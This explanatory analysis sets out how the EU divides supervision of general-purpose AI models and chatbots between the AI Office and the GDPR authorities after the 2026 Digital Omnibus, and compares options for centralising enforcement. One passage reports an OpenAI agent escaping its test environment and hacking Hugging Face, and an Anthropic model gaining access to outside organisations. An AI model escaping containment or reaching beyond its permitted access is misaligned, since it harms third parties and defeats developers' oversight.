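Only the Commission has the authority to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document each model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with developers informally until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to compel them to comply.

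National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe, supervise most AI systems. Each one polices its own country's market, and none acts as lead authority.

### What changed in 2026

A chatbot made by the company that trained the underlying model doesn't fit neatly into this division. It is a system, but the AI Office already supervises the model inside it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deals with this by rewriting Article 75 of the AI Act. (The Digital Omnibus proposal on the GDPR is a separate text.) The AI Office now has exclusive competence over two kinds of system:

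- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or companies in the same corporate group developed both
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are themselves one

Because the first rule covers whole corporate groups, a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving the chatbot to a sister company. If it sold the chatbot business to an unrelated company, national authorities would take over supervising the chatbot, while the AI Office would still supervise the model.

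Four exceptions to the first rule leave systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- systems used in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems used in the administration of justice

The AI Office has authority over a deployer only if the deployer also made the system or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. If a school in Lyon uses a company's chatbot, the French authorities check how the school uses it.

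The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the rules it concerns apply in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's exclusive competence over the two kinds of system, and its power to enforce the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties for models released before August 2025 |
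| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the date for older models. The AI Office has gained authority over chatbots, but it cannot enforce the high-risk rules against them until those rules apply at the end of 2027.

### One chatbot under both laws

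Suppose the laboratory in San Francisco offers its chatbot throughout the EU, and its Dublin office makes the decisions about Europeans' data. Both laws apply to the chatbot, and the supervisor depends on what has gone wrong:

| What has gone wrong | Law | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory scraped data about Europeans without a legal ground | GDPR | The Irish authority |
| The chatbot invents a criminal record for the teacher in Warsaw | GDPR | The Irish authority, after she complains in Warsaw |
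| The public summary of the training data is too vague | AI Act | The AI Office |
| The laboratory never tested whether the model helps people write malware | AI Act | The AI Office |
| The chatbot does not tell users that they are talking to an AI | AI Act | The AI Office |
| Thieves copy the model's weights | AI Act, and the GDPR if the weights contain personal data | The AI Office, and possibly the Irish authority |
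| A bank in Frankfurt builds an unfair credit-scoring tool on the model | Both | Normally Germany's financial supervisor under the AI Act, and Hesse's authority under the GDPR |

A data protection authority has no mandate to handle the malware case. The teacher's case is largely outside the AI Office's mandate. She can complain to the Office, but the AI Act gives her no right to have a false statement corrected. At most, her complaint could be evidence of a wider fault in the chatbot.

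The AI Office might find that the laboratory had assessed the model's risks properly, while the Irish authority found that the laboratory had no right to collect the data. The two supervisors' orders could also conflict. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can make a company keep all the data and documents the Office needs to check a chatbot, but the Irish authority can order the same company to erase a training set. Article 75a has no rule on which order takes precedence, so the supervisors would have to work out a compromise, such as a sealed copy.

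Each supervisor may also hold evidence that the other needs. Article 77 of the AI Act lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents from market surveillance authorities. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the Irish authority should qualify. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority when it supervises a chatbot, but it supervises models under different provisions. It is therefore less clear that the Irish authority could use Article 77 to get the records it would most want, which are those about how a model was trained. Article 75a also allows the information the AI Office collects under it to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with Article 77.

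### The two designs compared

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is competent for a developer | The authority of the country where it has its main or single establishment | The AI Office, for its models and for its own systems built on them |
| What happens if it moves its office | The lead can change, even during a case | The AI Office remains competent |
| What national authorities can do if they disagree | Force a vote in the European Data Protection Board | Ask the AI Office to act on a system, and receive its reasons if it refuses |
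| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of the rules on models |
| Independence | Guaranteed by the EU treaties | None from the Commission |

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are established. Under the Act, OpenAI's move to Dublin would therefore not have changed its supervisor, so the dispute over the Garante's fine could not have arisen. This is the clearest advantage of central supervision, which also removes any reason for companies to choose a country for its regulator.

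National authorities have much less influence under the AI Act. If one of them suspects that a chatbot breaks the rules, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. It can refuse, and national authorities have no procedure for outvoting it. Even making the request may be difficult in some countries. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points, which were due in August 2025. On the other hand, Hamburg's data protection authority can't demand even a reasoned answer within four months when it wants Dublin's to open an inquiry.

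The AI Office's powers are better suited to supervising AI. It can evaluate a model itself and demand the access it needs to do so, whereas a data protection authority often has to rely on the developer's own tests. For the systems under its exclusive competence, it can enter a company's premises in any member state and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company disobeys. However, neither the AI Office nor the Irish authority can enter a company's office in San Francisco.

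It can also turn a company's promises about such a system into a binding decision, and must then publish the company's name and the decision's main content. The private-message commitments that the Irish authority announced in December 2026 came with neither.

A company can challenge an AI Office decision in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. Unlike an appeal against an Irish fine, this challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. But the EU courts aren't fast either, as WhatsApp's unfinished case against the Board shows.

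### What the AI Office has done since August

Just before the AI Office gained its powers, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

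On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

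The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

The Commission's language became sharper in September, when a spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these documents insufficient and sent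 formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The case for the exemption looks weaker if the company was testing a model that it already sold. If the exemption does apply, it leaves a gap in the AI Office's supervision at the stage where some of the most serious accidents have happened, though the GDPR still applies there if personal data is involved.

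No fine, recall or finding of infringement by the AI Office appears to be public. Four months is too short to blame it for that, since the Irish authority's inquiry into PaLM 2 has lasted more than two years. The AI Office has moved quickly to ask questions, but nobody yet knows whether it can finish a contested case any faster. Centralising supervision does not in itself make a regulator prefer formal decisions. The AI Office has begun with talks, much as the Irish authority does, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that it has conducted what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers over the past year.

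### The Digital Services Act's middle course

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which covers illegal content and other risks on online services, divides supervision by the size of the service. Most services answer to the authority of the country where they have their main establishment, much as under the GDPR. The Commission takes over much of the supervision once it designates a service as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only the Commission can enforce the special duties of these services, above all the duty to assess and reduce risks to society. The home country can enforce their other duties only if the Commission has not opened a case about the same infringement. The largest services pay the Commission an annual fee for their supervision, so no single country's taxpayers bear the cost.

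A similar rule for the GDPR would leave the Irish authority in charge of an Irish online shop but move supervision of the chatbots with the most users to Brussels. The Irish authority, which is struggling with its workload, would no longer have to handle the most expensive cases.

A threshold based on users fits AI training poorly. A developer can scrape pages about nearly everyone in Europe before it has any European users, and a company that only publishes model weights may never know how many people use them. A better threshold for training would be based on the number of people whose data the developer collects, though developers often cannot say what that number is.

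Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X, shows how complicated the middle course can become. X is a designated very large platform, so the AI Office supervises Grok on X under the AI Act. Other Commission officials supervise X under the Digital Services Act, and the Irish authority is investigating Grok's sexualised images under the GDPR. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI let the Commission use information it obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. A central supervisor may therefore be unable to combine all the evidence held within its own institution.

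### A central authority for the GDPR

Two legal scholars have proposed a central authority to enforce the GDPR in what they call cases of common European concern, meaning those that threaten the rights of people throughout the EU and that national authorities cannot handle effectively. They would keep the one-stop-shop for ordinary disputes, such as one between a Hungarian pizzeria and a customer in Austria.

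Four factors would help identify such cases: how many people or countries are affected, how serious the threat is, how complex the case is and whether the company comes from outside the EU. The law could set a default threshold, for instance ten million users in at least six member states. The central authority could still take over cases below the threshold and send cases above it back to national authorities. A start-up with a dangerous facial recognition product in three countries could then come under central supervision, while a chess website with users across the EU might stay with its national authority.

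This flexibility makes the proposal more suitable for AI than the Digital Services Act's threshold, because the authority could take a case about training before the product had any users. It also makes the proposal less predictable, because a developer could not be sure who its supervisor was until the authority decided. Companies would probably challenge those decisions in court.

The scholars argue that the EU is constitutionally obliged to centralise these cases. Their argument runs as follows:

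1. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union require independent authorities to control compliance with data protection rules. No other right in the Charter comes with such a requirement.
2. Effective control is therefore part of the right itself. If the authorities are organised so that they cannot exercise it, the EU is failing to protect a fundamental right.
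3. The one-stop-shop cannot provide effective control in cases of common European concern. It overloads a few authorities, exposes them to their own country's interests and protects people unequally. Common procedural rules do not cure this, because the causes lie in the structure.
4. The EU's legislators must therefore centralise these cases, and can choose only how to do it.

The first two steps are convincing, but the third is weaker because it requires showing that nothing short of centralisation would work. The scholars criticised the Commission's 2023 draft of the new procedural rules, but nobody has yet tried the final version. More money for lead authorities, shared among the member states, might also help. A court would probably give the legislators time to try such remedies before holding that the treaties require a new authority. The argument therefore supports the EU's power to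 centralise these cases more strongly than a duty to do so.

One legal objection to centralisation is the *Meroni* doctrine, which dates from a 1958 judgment. Under it, the EU may not give wide discretion to agencies that the treaties do not provide for, and a data protection authority needs a lot of discretion. Some scholars answer that the treaties do provide for independent data protection authorities, so the doctrine does not prevent centralisation. They compare the proposed authority to the European Central Bank, which has broad powers to supervise banks because the treaties allow it.

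The requirement that data protection authorities be independent also limits who could do the job. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU law by letting its state governments oversee these authorities. The AI Office is part of the Commission and would hardly meet that requirement, so the EU could not simply put it in charge of enforcing the GDPR. The scholars suggest giving the job to a new agency, to the European Data Protection Board, or to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

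### Objections to a central supervisor

Political influence is a serious problem for the AI Office because the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry. Fortune (2026) describes the AI Office's new enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) mentions US tariff threats as a source of pressure. A commissioner might go easy on an American developer to protect car exports, or be hard on it to help a European rival. Ireland has a conflict of interest too, but it concerns jobs and tax revenue in one country. An independent GDPR authority would avoid much of this if its leaders had secure terms and the Commission did not control its budget.

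A central body is also further from the people who complain, though this matters mainly if their complaint is rejected. The teacher in Warsaw could still file her complaint in Polish with the Polish authority, which would pass it on to Brussels instead of Dublin. But if it were rejected, she would normally have to challenge the EU body's decision in Luxembourg instead of in a Polish court.

If cases moved to Brussels, the AI Office could be short of staff too. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about an eighth of the Irish authority's staff, though the comparison is rough because the unit is only part of the AI Office and the Irish authority also handles thousands of ordinary complaints. The Digital Omnibus on AI promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget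 negotiations. The GDPR's similar promise about national authorities has not prevented backlogs. A central body does at least spread the cost over all the member states, and the AI Office can also charge companies for the cost of cases in which it finds that their systems broke the rules. A new GDPR authority would take years to learn what the Irish staff already know about AI products.

The last objection is that if a central supervisor misreads the law or ignores a danger, the mistake applies everywhere. The same is true of a lead authority, but the other authorities can force a correction, as they did in the WhatsApp case. They have no comparable way to overrule the AI Office. A member state could sue the Commission, but governments seldom go to court over a single company's product.

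Making the Board the central GDPR authority would reduce this risk, because the national authorities would vote on every major decision. The Board would need its own investigators, which it has never had. It would also need a rule for opening cases that most of its members would prefer not to open.
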